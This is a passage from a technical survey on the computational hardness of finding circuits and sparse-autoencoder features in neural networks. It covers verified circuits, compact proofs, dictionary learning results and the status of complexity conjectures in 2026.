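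But the proof also assumes that any activations from one input can occur together with any activations of other components from another input. A layered network meets this assumption only in trivial cases where every neuron after the first hidden layer is constant across the region. The first hidden layer determines every later neuron, so its activations on one input can occur with a later neuron's activation on another only if that neuron has the same activation on both.

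One can repair the argument by letting each patched component take any value in an interval. The interval must contain every value the component can compute from inputs in the region and values in the other components' intervals. The value a component computes then always lies in its interval, so adding the component to the circuit cannot create a new failure. This test is stricter, so the resulting circuits may be larger.

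Their slowest algorithm uses the duality between circuits and blocking sets. It finds blocking sets of up to three components, then computes the smallest set that overlaps them all. The size of that set is a lower limit on the size of a circuit, and if the set itself passes the test, it is a minimum circuit. A network of 34 neurons requires up to 6,579 verifier calls, one for each removal the algorithm tries. No circuit in the experiments was smaller than the limit, but the limit is guaranteed only if the test is monotonic.

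### How the verified circuits compared

Hadad and colleagues ran two versions of the greedy algorithm on four vision networks. The sampling version compared the circuit with the network on only three images of the same class. The verified version required the circuit to agree with the network on the whole region around those images. They then used the verifier to check whether the circuits from the sampling version also agreed with the network throughout the region.

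| Network | Components | Sampling: size | Sampling: time | Sampling: robust | Verified: size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

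All the verified circuits were robust, and they were only slightly larger. But these networks are tiny. The digit classifier has 10,479 weights and biases, while GPT-2 small has more than 100 million. Even so, each removal took between 18 and 41 seconds on average. Verifier queries timed out after 45 seconds. If the verifier cannot settle a component's removal in that time, the component must stay in the circuit for the guarantee to hold, so timeouts can make verified circuits larger than necessary.

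The baseline is also weak, since testing three images gives little reason to expect agreement on other inputs. A fairer comparison would give the sampling version more images or let it search for perturbations that cause disagreement.

The sampled and verified circuits are similar in size only when the region is small. For the digit classifier, increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average size of the verified circuits from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits remained robust. The failure rate also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. When it only had to keep half of the network's original lead over the runner-up class, 73 percent of the sampled digit circuits were robust. They averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the verified circuits.

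In the patching experiments, circuits found by patching in zeros or averages were robust in 33 to 63 percent of cases, while the verified circuits were always robust. For the photograph classifier, however, the verified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplified the network.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies solvers to narrow claims about transformer circuits, such as whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated domain. The solver can check some circuits directly. If a circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a symbolic description of it instead. A third approach replaces the circuit's attention mechanism with the program, which makes the claim easier to verify, but the claim is then about the modified model.

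### Proving that an input can go

Even for a simple model, the answer can depend on which inputs one checks. Simas (2026) studies when one can remove an input variable, such as a sensor, without changing any of a system's decisions (*Less Is Harder Than More*). Checking whether a single variable can be removed is coNP-complete for systems described by logic circuits. The proof, which resembles the earlier one for globally necessary features, adds a bit that affects the decision only where a formula is false, so the bit can be removed exactly when the formula is always true.

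Simas then examined a decision tree with 121 leaves that classifies handwritten digits. Each image consisted of 16 blocks, each with one of four brightness levels. On the 510 distinct images held out from training, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction. On all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, the minimum was 15. For each of the four blocks that had looked unnecessary, Simas produced two images that differ only in that block and receive different predictions.

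The larger check was feasible because comparing pairs of leaves is enough to answer global questions about a decision tree. Many of the 4.3 billion images do not look like handwriting, so a check restricted to realistic inputs might find a minimum between 11 and 15.

### When the examples change

A circuit can also depend on which examples the researcher chose. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee against this that works with any discovery algorithm. In their main vision experiments, they randomly delete each example with probability 0.6, run the algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component if, with 99.9 percent confidence, it has more than a 95 percent chance of being in the resulting circuit. They leave out components that the algorithm consistently rejects and those whose inclusion varies too much between runs.

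To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose someone swaps one example for another. With probability 0.6, the random deletion removes the changed example, and the algorithm runs on the same data as before. The swap can therefore lower a component's chance of inclusion by at most 0.4, from above 0.95 to above 0.55, still a majority. In general, if p is the deletion probability and τ the threshold, the component is still included in a majority of runs after r changes as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. These settings allow one change. With larger datasets and more deletion, the team reached a guarantee for 59 changes.

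The argument guarantees that the majority vote stays the same after the change, but their theorem includes the stronger claim that the component would still pass the threshold. That claim fails for an algorithm that includes a certain neuron unless one odd image is present. Without that image, the neuron is in every circuit. Once someone swaps the image in, the neuron appears in only 60 percent of the runs, so the method no longer keeps it.

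A stable circuit can still be unfaithful. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Anani and colleagues measured a circuit's accuracy on images of that class. Their stable circuits reached 95 percent with about a third of the network's channels, while ordinary circuits reached 83 percent with 70 percent of the channels. The full network reached only 78 percent. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the stable circuits scored 94 percent and the network 7 percent, so the circuits were not reproducing the network's behavior. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score on crocodile images by this measure. The results for GPT-2 small are more convincing evidence of faithfulness. The full model, the ordinary circuits and the stable circuits all scored 100 percent on three tasks, and the stable circuits used 38 to 75 percent fewer edges than the ordinary ones.

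### Turning an explanation into a proof

One can use an explanation to prove that the network performs well on average, instead of checking agreement on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

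Each proof combines a computation on the network's weights, which produces a number, with a general argument that this number is never higher than the true accuracy for any network of this design. Wherever the explanation treats part of the network as unimportant, the proof assumes that this part takes the most harmful values possible. The lower bound on accuracy therefore still holds if the explanation is wrong, but it is weak.

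| Proof | Part of the explanation it uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | How the network divides into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The attention and copying mechanism as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic with simplified matrices | The same, with low-rank approximations | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

For each sequence, the cubic proof considers simpler sequences built from its largest number, its last number and at most one other. If the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than checking every sequence, and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Proofs shorter than the cubic one lower the guaranteed accuracy much more, and some of the 102 strategies that the team tried guarantee almost none.

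The main obstacle is the accumulation of small errors. The matrix that controls attention is very close to a simple pattern in which only the size of the attended number matters. But it is a product of several matrices, and approximating each of them leaves a small error. In the trained network, these errors mostly don't reinforce one another. Without an explanation for this, a proof has to assume the worst case, in which the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small. If so, the problem would probably be worse in deeper networks.

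Proofs of the same length also gave tighter bounds for networks whose attention matrix was closer to the simple pattern, so the bound measures how faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers found by other methods.

### What random tests can establish

Most researchers check circuits by sampling. If a circuit disagrees with its network on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes N independent random tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1 percent and N = 299, this is just under 5 percent, so 299 tests without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the circuit disagrees on less than 1 percent of inputs. In general, about 3/p tests are enough for this level of confidence, regardless of network size.

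This calculation assumes that the researcher chose the circuit before drawing the test examples. If the same examples guided the search, the bound has to cover every circuit that the search might have returned. GPT-2 small has 2¹⁴⁴ subsets of attention heads, but the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subsets. About 10,300 random examples are enough to be 95 percent confident that every subset matching the model on all of them differs from it on less than 1 percent of inputs.

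Random tests also measure averages very well. For the transformers that find the largest number, testing 100,000 random sequences would show with 99.9 percent confidence that the true accuracy is at most 0.6 percentage points below the measured one. This bound is much tighter than any from the short proofs, but the proofs give certainty and a measure of the explanation's quality, which accuracy tests alone do not.

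*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a more direct test, causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, then checks whether the behavior stays the same. The survey reports that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behavior. With errors that large, a few tests are usually enough to show that a circuit does not match the model exactly, so it is more useful to measure the size of the error.

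Random tests miss rare failures. Suppose a 3-SAT formula with 50 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment. In the network built from it, the circuit without c is wrong on one input out of 2⁵⁰, and a million random tests would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding that input. Such a circuit is faithful enough for most purposes, but not if an attacker can choose the input or if the one exception is the behavior the researcher is looking for. Tests on typical data also give no guarantee about unusual data, as Simas's digit classifier shows.

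## Sparse coding, dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

The circuits discussed so far consist of neurons, filters or attention heads. These can be awkward units for an explanation, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation vector is a sum of the few features that are active. Finding the features is a dictionary learning problem, and some researchers build circuits from the features they find. Working out which features make up a given vector is a sparse coding problem. Both problems are NP-hard in general.

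### The two problems

A dictionary is a matrix D with d rows and N columns. The columns, called atoms, are vectors of length 1, one for each feature. In sparse coding, the input is a dictionary and a vector y, and the task is to write y with as few atoms as possible:

minimize ‖x‖₀ subject to ‖Dx − y‖ ≤ δ

The code x gives each atom a coefficient, ‖x‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients, and δ is the permitted error. A common variant instead minimizes the error using at most k atoms.

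In dictionary learning, the input is a set of p vectors, the columns of a matrix Y, together with the number of atoms N. The task is to find both the dictionary and the codes:

minimize ‖X‖₀ subject to DX = Y

For example, the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, −1) have a total of six nonzero entries in ordinary coordinates. With one atom in the direction of (1, 1) and another in the direction of (1, −1), each vector needs only one nonzero coefficient, or three in all. The problem is interesting only if N is smaller than p, because otherwise the dictionary could include every data vector as an atom.

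### Sparse coding from exact cover

Natarajan proved in 1995 that sparse coding is NP-hard, and Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda also showed in *Adaptive greedy approximations* (1997) that the smallest error is hard to approximate. Gilbert's lecture *Algorithms for sparse analysis* presents a hardness proof that starts from exact cover by 3-sets. This is the problem of deciding, given a list of possible three-person teams, whether some of the teams together include every person exactly once.

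Suppose the people are A to F and the possible teams are ABC, ABD, CDE and DEF. Each team becomes an atom with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everyone else. (Scaling the atoms to length 1 changes only the coefficients.) The target vector is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the encoding can use at most k = 2 atoms, a third of the number of people. ABC and DEF are an exact cover, and their atoms add up to the target. Any two atoms together have at most six nonzero entries, so they can cover all six people only if the teams don't overlap.

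If there is no exact cover, any two teams leave somebody out, and that person's entry is 0 when it should be 1. The smallest error is therefore either 0 or at least 1. An efficient algorithm that came within any factor of the smallest error could tell these cases apart, so none exists unless P = NP.

The problem remains hard even when extra atoms are allowed. In *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, Tillmann (2014) used the set cover problem to show that approximating the smallest number of atoms within a factor of (1 − α) ln d is NP-hard for every α between 0 and 1.

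### Dictionary learning is hard even without sparse coding

When the dictionary D is square and invertible, sparse coding is trivial because each vector y has exactly one code, x = D⁻¹y. Tillmann proved that dictionary learning is NP-hard even in this case, so its hardness does not come only from the sparse coding problems it involves.

The proof uses matrix sparsification, the problem of finding an invertible matrix B that minimizes the number of nonzero entries in BM for a given matrix M. If the columns of M are the data, an invertible dictionary D gives the codes X = D⁻¹M, so finding the dictionary with the sparsest codes is the same as finding the best B, with B = D⁻¹. The problem is hard even if M contains only 0s and 1s, so this result, unlike the subset sum arguments, does not depend on numbers with many digits.

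Tillmann also ruled out efficient approximation within a factor of 2^(log^(1−ε) d) for any ε > 0. For small ε, this factor grows faster than any power of log d but more slowly than any power of d. The result assumes that some problems in NP have no quasi-polynomial algorithm (one whose running time is d raised to a power of log d), which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

### When a greedy search finds the sparsest code

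Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy algorithm for sparse coding. It picks the atom whose inner product with y is largest in absolute value. It then finds the combination of the atoms picked so far that best approximates y, subtracts it from y, and repeats the search on the remainder.

The algorithm can go wrong when atoms resemble one another. For example, suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), and the vector y = (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the first two. Those two each have an overlap of 1 with y, but the third has an overlap of 4/3, so the algorithm picks it first. With a limit of two atoms, the algorithm then misses the exact answer and leaves an error of 0.45.

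The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest overlap between two different atoms. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the sparsest code whenever it has k atoms and

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To see why, we can scale y so that its largest coefficient is 1. The overlap of y with that coefficient's atom is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, because each of the other k − 1 atoms can cancel at most μ. An atom outside the code overlaps y by at most kμ. The first pick is therefore right if 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. The remainder is again a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument repeats until nothing is left.

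Basis pursuit also succeeds under the same condition. It minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero coefficients, which turns the search into a linear program solvable in polynomial time.

In the three-atom example, μ is ⅔ and the limit is 1.25, so the theorem covers only vectors that need one atom. In the exact cover proof, two teams that share one member have an overlap of ⅓ after scaling, which also restricts the guarantee to one atom. The hard cases are thus dictionaries with strongly overlapping atoms. Gilbert remarks that natural dictionaries are far from arbitrary and may allow fast algorithms.

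### 16,384 features in 768 dimensions

The activations of GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions. Suppose they contain 16,384 features, of which 32 are active at a time. There are about 10⁹⁹ possible sets of 32 active features, far too many to try.

With more atoms than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

μ ≥ √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))) = √(15,616/(768 × 16,383)) ≈ 0.035

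The limit in Tropp's theorem is then (1 + 28.4)/2 = 14.7, so even the best imaginable dictionary of this size has a guarantee for at most 14 active features. For vectors that are only approximately sparse, a second theorem of Tropp's covers only up to nine active features here and allows an error about 7.4 times the smallest possible error.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data with these dimensions and an average of 34 active features. The average feature has an overlap of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor, so coherence is at least that high and the guarantee shrinks to at most three features.

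But coherence is a pessimistic measure, because one pair of similar atoms is enough to raise it. A better guarantee comes from the restricted isometry property, which requires D to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code. Two different sparse codes then cannot produce the same vector. Random dictionaries have this property with high probability when the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k ln(N/k). In the experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), recovery began to work when that constant was about 2. For 32 active features out of 16,384, this comes to about 400 dimensions, so 768 would be more than enough. As with the huge number of possible power grids in the spanning tree problem, the 10⁹⁹ candidates are not an obstacle here.

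However, the property is hard to confirm for a particular trained dictionary, because it must hold for every small set of atoms. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) propose checking it only for combinations of atoms that occur in the data. This is feasible, but it gives a guarantee only for data with those combinations.

### Learning a dictionary from random codes

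Dictionary learning also becomes easier when the codes are random rather than chosen by an adversary. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) studied square dictionaries with random sparse codes in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*. They proved that on the order of n log n data vectors are enough to determine the codes in n dimensions, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm that probably recovers the dictionary if the codes are sparse enough. Tillmann's hardness proof also uses square dictionaries, so the easy and hard cases differ only in where the data come from.

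Superposition requires a dictionary with more atoms than the dimension d. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns such dictionaries when no two atoms overlap by more than a constant divided by √d. The algorithm tolerates noise and handles almost as many active features as the best sparse coding algorithms can when given the true dictionary.

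Features of language may not fit such models. A "golden retriever" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is, and related topics tend to appear together. The theorems show that dictionary learning isn't always hard, but they don't show that it is easy for the activations of a trained network.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to compress and rebuild another network's activations. It has two parts:

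z = σ(Wy + b)
ŷ = Dz + c

The encoder turns an activation vector y into a code z using a matrix W, a bias b and a simple nonlinear function σ, such as ReLU or TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder uses the dictionary D and a bias c to compute a reconstruction ŷ from z. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖². With ReLU, training usually also penalizes the sum of the activations in z to encourage sparsity.

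Classical sparse coding solves a new optimization problem for every vector. An SAE does most of the computation once, during training, and then computes each code in a single step. Statisticians call this amortized inference, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortized solution to sparse coding. The amortization gap is the difference between the SAE's codes and the optimal codes.

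### Why one step cannot always be exact

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder with one linear map and a ReLU always has a nonzero amortisation gap if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to see why. Let the atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃ point 120 degrees apart, so that the inner product of any two is −½. An encoder that takes the inner product of y with each atom gives the following results:

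| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ alone | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| d₂ alone | (−½, 1, −½) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| d₁ and d₂ | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The encoder finds the right features in all three cases but gets their strengths wrong in the last. Doubling its weights would correct the strengths in the last case but make them wrong in the first two.

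No other weights work either. When feature 1 is active alone, entry 1 must be 1 before the ReLU and the other entries must be at most 0. The same holds for feature 2 and entry 2. When both are active, the linear map adds the two results, and entry 1 must still be 1, so feature 2 must contribute 0 to it. Repeating this for every pair shows that each feature affects only its own entry. The map from features to entries would then have rank N, which is impossible because it passes through activations with fewer than N dimensions.

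The correct code in this theorem's example is easy to compute, but the encoder is too simple to compute it, so the limitation does not come from NP-hardness. The theorem also requires exact codes for every possible combination. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work proved that similar encoders are approximately right on most random codes, and that encoders with several layers or steps can avoid the limitation.

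In practice the gap can be modest. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares orthogonal matching pursuit with the trained encoder of an SAE whose weights are mostly zero. About 82 percent of the atoms chosen by the two methods were the same. The pursuit's relative error was 0.024 lower, mainly because it recomputed the atoms' strengths, but it ran 2.6 times slower than the encoder. With an ordinary dense SAE, it was about 11,000 times slower.

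### Better encoders

O'Neill and colleagues also tested stronger encoders on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, classical sparse coding matched the true codes over 10 percent better than the SAE.

They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from GPT-2 small. They measured interpretability by having GPT-4o write an explanation of each sampled feature and a second copy use that explanation to predict which text would activate the feature. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, compared with about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. Better optimization alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although they had not tuned sparse coding for this scale.

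Later results are similarly mixed. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, which selects atoms one at a time, each reducing the remaining error. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews tests of this design on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. The design reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs, but its features were less useful for classifying text, and training took much longer. Optimizing the codes further with a fixed dictionary also improved reconstruction but hardly changed the classification scores.

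### Separating the dictionary from the codes

If the hardness of sparse coding were the main problem, methods should fail even when given the true dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They withheld some combinations of features during training, then used the recovered codes to predict whether one feature was strong in the withheld combinations. They optimized with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients.

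| Dictionary | Source of the codes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | About 97% accuracy, from 50 to 10,000 features |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | Poor match to the true features |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | No meaningful improvement |
| Learned by alternating between codes and dictionary | FISTA | 92% accuracy up to about 500 features; poor match at 10,000 |

The obstacle was therefore the SAEs' learned dictionaries, not sparse coding. Their atoms pointed in the wrong directions, and no method of computing codes could correct this.

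A lack of data explains some failures, but not those of the SAEs. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the alternating method's match to the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 (1 is perfect) once it had 1,000 examples. The SAEs still scored lower, however many examples they received. Computational hardness cannot explain their failure either, since another algorithm solved the same problem quickly.

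At 10,000 features, the alternating method failed too. This result looks the most like computational hardness, but too little data or poor local optima could also explain it. Tillmann's theorem doesn't determine the cause, because it concerns worst-case data and these codes were random.

The advantage was small on real activations, where the true features are unknown. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, accuracy averaged 95.8 percent for the alternating method, 94.6 percent for an SAE and 95.6 percent for a classifier that used the raw activations. These tests did not include new combinations of concepts.

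Training can get stuck even on trivial problems. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two neurons. One neuron has activation 1 for either feature and outputs (½, ½), while the other is never active. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error, because (½, ½) is the best output for these activations and 1 is the best activation for this output. Using one neuron for each feature would give zero error.

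### When the best solution has the wrong features

A dictionary learning algorithm that always finds the sparsest solution could still return the wrong dictionary. Suppose the true features are "dog" and "golden retriever", and the second is active only together with the first, at equal strength. The true dictionary uses two nonzero coefficients to represent a golden retriever. A dictionary with one atom for "dog" and another for the sum of both features uses only one for any dog, so this second dictionary is the sparsest solution. Its "dog" atom stays inactive for golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption and have found it in SAEs trained on language models.

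An SAE can also have low reconstruction error without learning the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three common designs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings, so ordinary training could solve the problem in at least that setting.

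The experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest more directly that the objective is at fault. Their data include correlated features and hierarchies like the one above. The SAEs with matching pursuit had the lowest reconstruction error but matched the true features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved these SAEs' reconstruction but worsened their match to the true features. The more flexible search was exploiting accidental overlaps between atoms, and a search that was even better at finding low error might exploit them more.

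The best SAE in these experiments reached an F1 score of 0.88 for detecting the features it had learned. (F1 combines the share of true activations that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.) Simple linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so these features are easy to detect when labels are available. The SAEs had no labels. They also had only 4,096 atoms for 16,384 features, which rewards atoms that mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the smaller size because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer atoms than the model has features.

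*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs generally cannot recover all the true features, but that the true features are an optimal solution when almost every input activates only one of them and no two atoms have a positive inner product. The three atoms at 120 degrees meet the second condition, and their encoder was exact whenever only one feature was active. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves recovery for a modified training method under less extreme conditions, including nearly orthogonal features and a limit on how many are active at once.

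### When the data allow several answers

Sometimes no objective or algorithm could identify the right code. For example, if the atom (0, 0, −1) is added to the earlier three-atom dictionary, the vector (1, 1, 0) has two exact codes that each use two atoms with positive coefficients. One is the sum of the first two atoms, and the other is 1.5 times (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) plus 0.5 times the new atom.

Nelson and colleagues proved that this can happen with SAEs. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same dictionary but activate different features on the same input. To fix this, they allow negative coefficients, make the encoder more expressive and keep atoms that occur together distinct. The resulting SAEs were more consistent between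 runs and had lower error than standard TopK SAEs. Consistency is a weaker requirement than correctness, since every run could converge on the same merged "golden retriever" atom.

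## The assumptions behind the hardness theorems

A reduction from clique to a circuit problem is correct whether or not P equals NP. An assumption is needed only to conclude that no fast algorithm exists. In October 2026, AI systems refuted one well-known conjecture about running times and proved another. The main theorems about circuits rely on neither conjecture, but some stronger claims did.

| Assumption | What depends on it | Status in December 2026 |
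|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | NP-hard, coNP-hard and #P-hard queries have no polynomial-time algorithm | Open |
| NP ≠ coNP | Global sufficient circuits are harder to find than local ones | Open |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Shallow networks and small circuits do not make the search tractable | Open, with less support than before |
| Some NP problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithm | Tillmann's limit on approximate dictionary learning | Open, with less support than before |
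| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | Exhaustive search is close to optimal for some queries | False |
| Unique Games Conjecture | None of the circuit theorems | Proved |

### The open conjectures

P versus NP was still unsolved in November 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity). He believes that solving it requires new techniques that AI won't find on its own. If P equaled NP, every query in NP, coNP or Σ₂ᵖ would have a polynomial-time algorithm, though it might be too slow to use.

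The gap between local and global circuits needs a stronger assumption. Complexity theorists usually assume that the polynomial hierarchy, which continues the sequence NP, Σ₂ᵖ and so on with more alternations of "there is" and "for every", does not collapse. For this gap, NP ≠ coNP is enough, because Σ₂ᵖ contains coNP. If Σ₂ᵖ equaled NP, coNP would be inside NP and the two would be equal. The assumption is also necessary. If NP equaled coNP, the claim that a circuit agrees with its network on every input would have a short proof. The circuit and that proof would together be a short proof for the global query, so the query would be in NP.

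### What the refutation of ETH removes

ETH is the hypothesis that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. OpenAI's algorithm refutes it by taking only about 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core on October 16 without human input. A simpler proof followed a month later, reported in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

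ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so its failure doesn't affect the NP-hardness results, but it undermines more precise claims about running time. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm finds a dominating set of k people among n in time f(k) times n to a power that grows more slowly than k. In the friendship network, ablation sets correspond exactly to dominating sets, so the same limit applied to them, and trying every set of k neurons was essentially the best one could do. That may still be true, because the failure of a hypothesis does not make its implications false, as Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity.

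ETH implied that FPT ≠ W[1]. If the two classes were equal, an algorithm could find cliques of size k in time f(k) times a fixed power of n, which ETH ruled out. The refutation of ETH therefore removes one argument for FPT ≠ W[1] but does not disprove it.

OpenAI's new algorithm does not find cliques quickly, as a search for ten mutual friends among 1,000 people shows. Naming the ten people takes only about 100 bits, but the condition that two of them are friends then involves 20 bits, and the algorithm needs conditions of a fixed length. The conditions can be kept short by using a variable for each person in each of the ten places, but that takes at least 10,000 variables. Exhaustive search has only about 2⁷⁸ groups to try, so this translation adds far more running time than the algorithm saves.

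Theorists had also defined a class M[1], which lies between FPT and W[1] and equals FPT exactly when ETH is false. The refutation of ETH therefore implies that M[1] equals FPT, but leaves open whether M[1] equals W[1].

Adolfi and colleagues (2024) wrote that both P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1] have extensive theoretical and empirical support. The theoretical support for FPT ≠ W[1] is now thinner, and much of the remaining support is that nobody has found a fast algorithm for clique. The same kind of evidence also favored ETH. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow called the strong version of ETH and the Unique Games Conjecture "quite strong" and doubted that anyone would disprove them soon, but the strong version of ETH was disproved ten years later.

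### Does the new algorithm help to find circuits?

The search for a small sufficient circuit translates into 3-SAT, but whether a faster 3-SAT algorithm would speed up the search depends on how many variables the translation needs. The formula has to encode the running total in every neuron, so its size grows with the number of connections multiplied by the number of binary digits in each total.

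In a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, exhaustive search over neurons tries at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits. The network has 90,000 connections, so a direct translation has at least that many variables. Even an algorithm whose exponent was only a tenth of the number of variables would take 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Exhaustive search over neurons is therefore better for densely connected networks.

Sparse networks are easier, at least in theory. If a network has a fixed number of layers, short weights and a number of connections proportional to its n neurons, the translation needs only on the order of n variables. For every c > 0, finding a smallest sufficient circuit then takes at most 2ᶜⁿ steps once n is large enough. This covers the five-layer vertex cover network when no junction has more than four streets. Under ETH, finding such a circuit in those networks would have required 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed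 c > 0. Both AI-found algorithms also count solutions, so they can count the sufficient circuits in such networks in a similar time. The papers on ETH don't state these consequences for circuits.

OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculated that it would improve on exhaustive search only once the input reached 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that no version of it will ever beat CDCL (conflict-driven clause learning), the standard method in SAT solvers.

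Faster algorithms for 3-SAT don't affect, even in theory, hardness proofs that start from subset sum, such as the one for networks three neurons wide. Translating subset sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables for those algorithms to help, so the best algorithms for subset sum still take roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps.

### Vertex cover after the Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables and the value of one determines the value of the other. It says that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all constraints can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which almost none can. OpenAI released an AI-found proof in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate vertex cover within any constant factor below 2 unless P = NP. The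 simple method of repeatedly picking an uncovered edge and adding both its endpoints achieves a factor of 2, so it is essentially optimal.

Adolfi and colleagues used vertex cover to rule out an approximation scheme for circuits, but their construction does not establish a similar limit for circuits. Their network has two neurons for each street, and every sufficient circuit must keep them all. Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions with 100 streets at each, or 50,000 streets in total. Each guard covers at most 100 streets, so the town needs at least 500 guards. A circuit corresponding to 500 guards has 2 × 50,000 + 500 + 2 = 100,502 neurons. Posting a guard at every junction takes 1,000 guards, but the corresponding circuit has 101,002 neurons, only about half a percent more.

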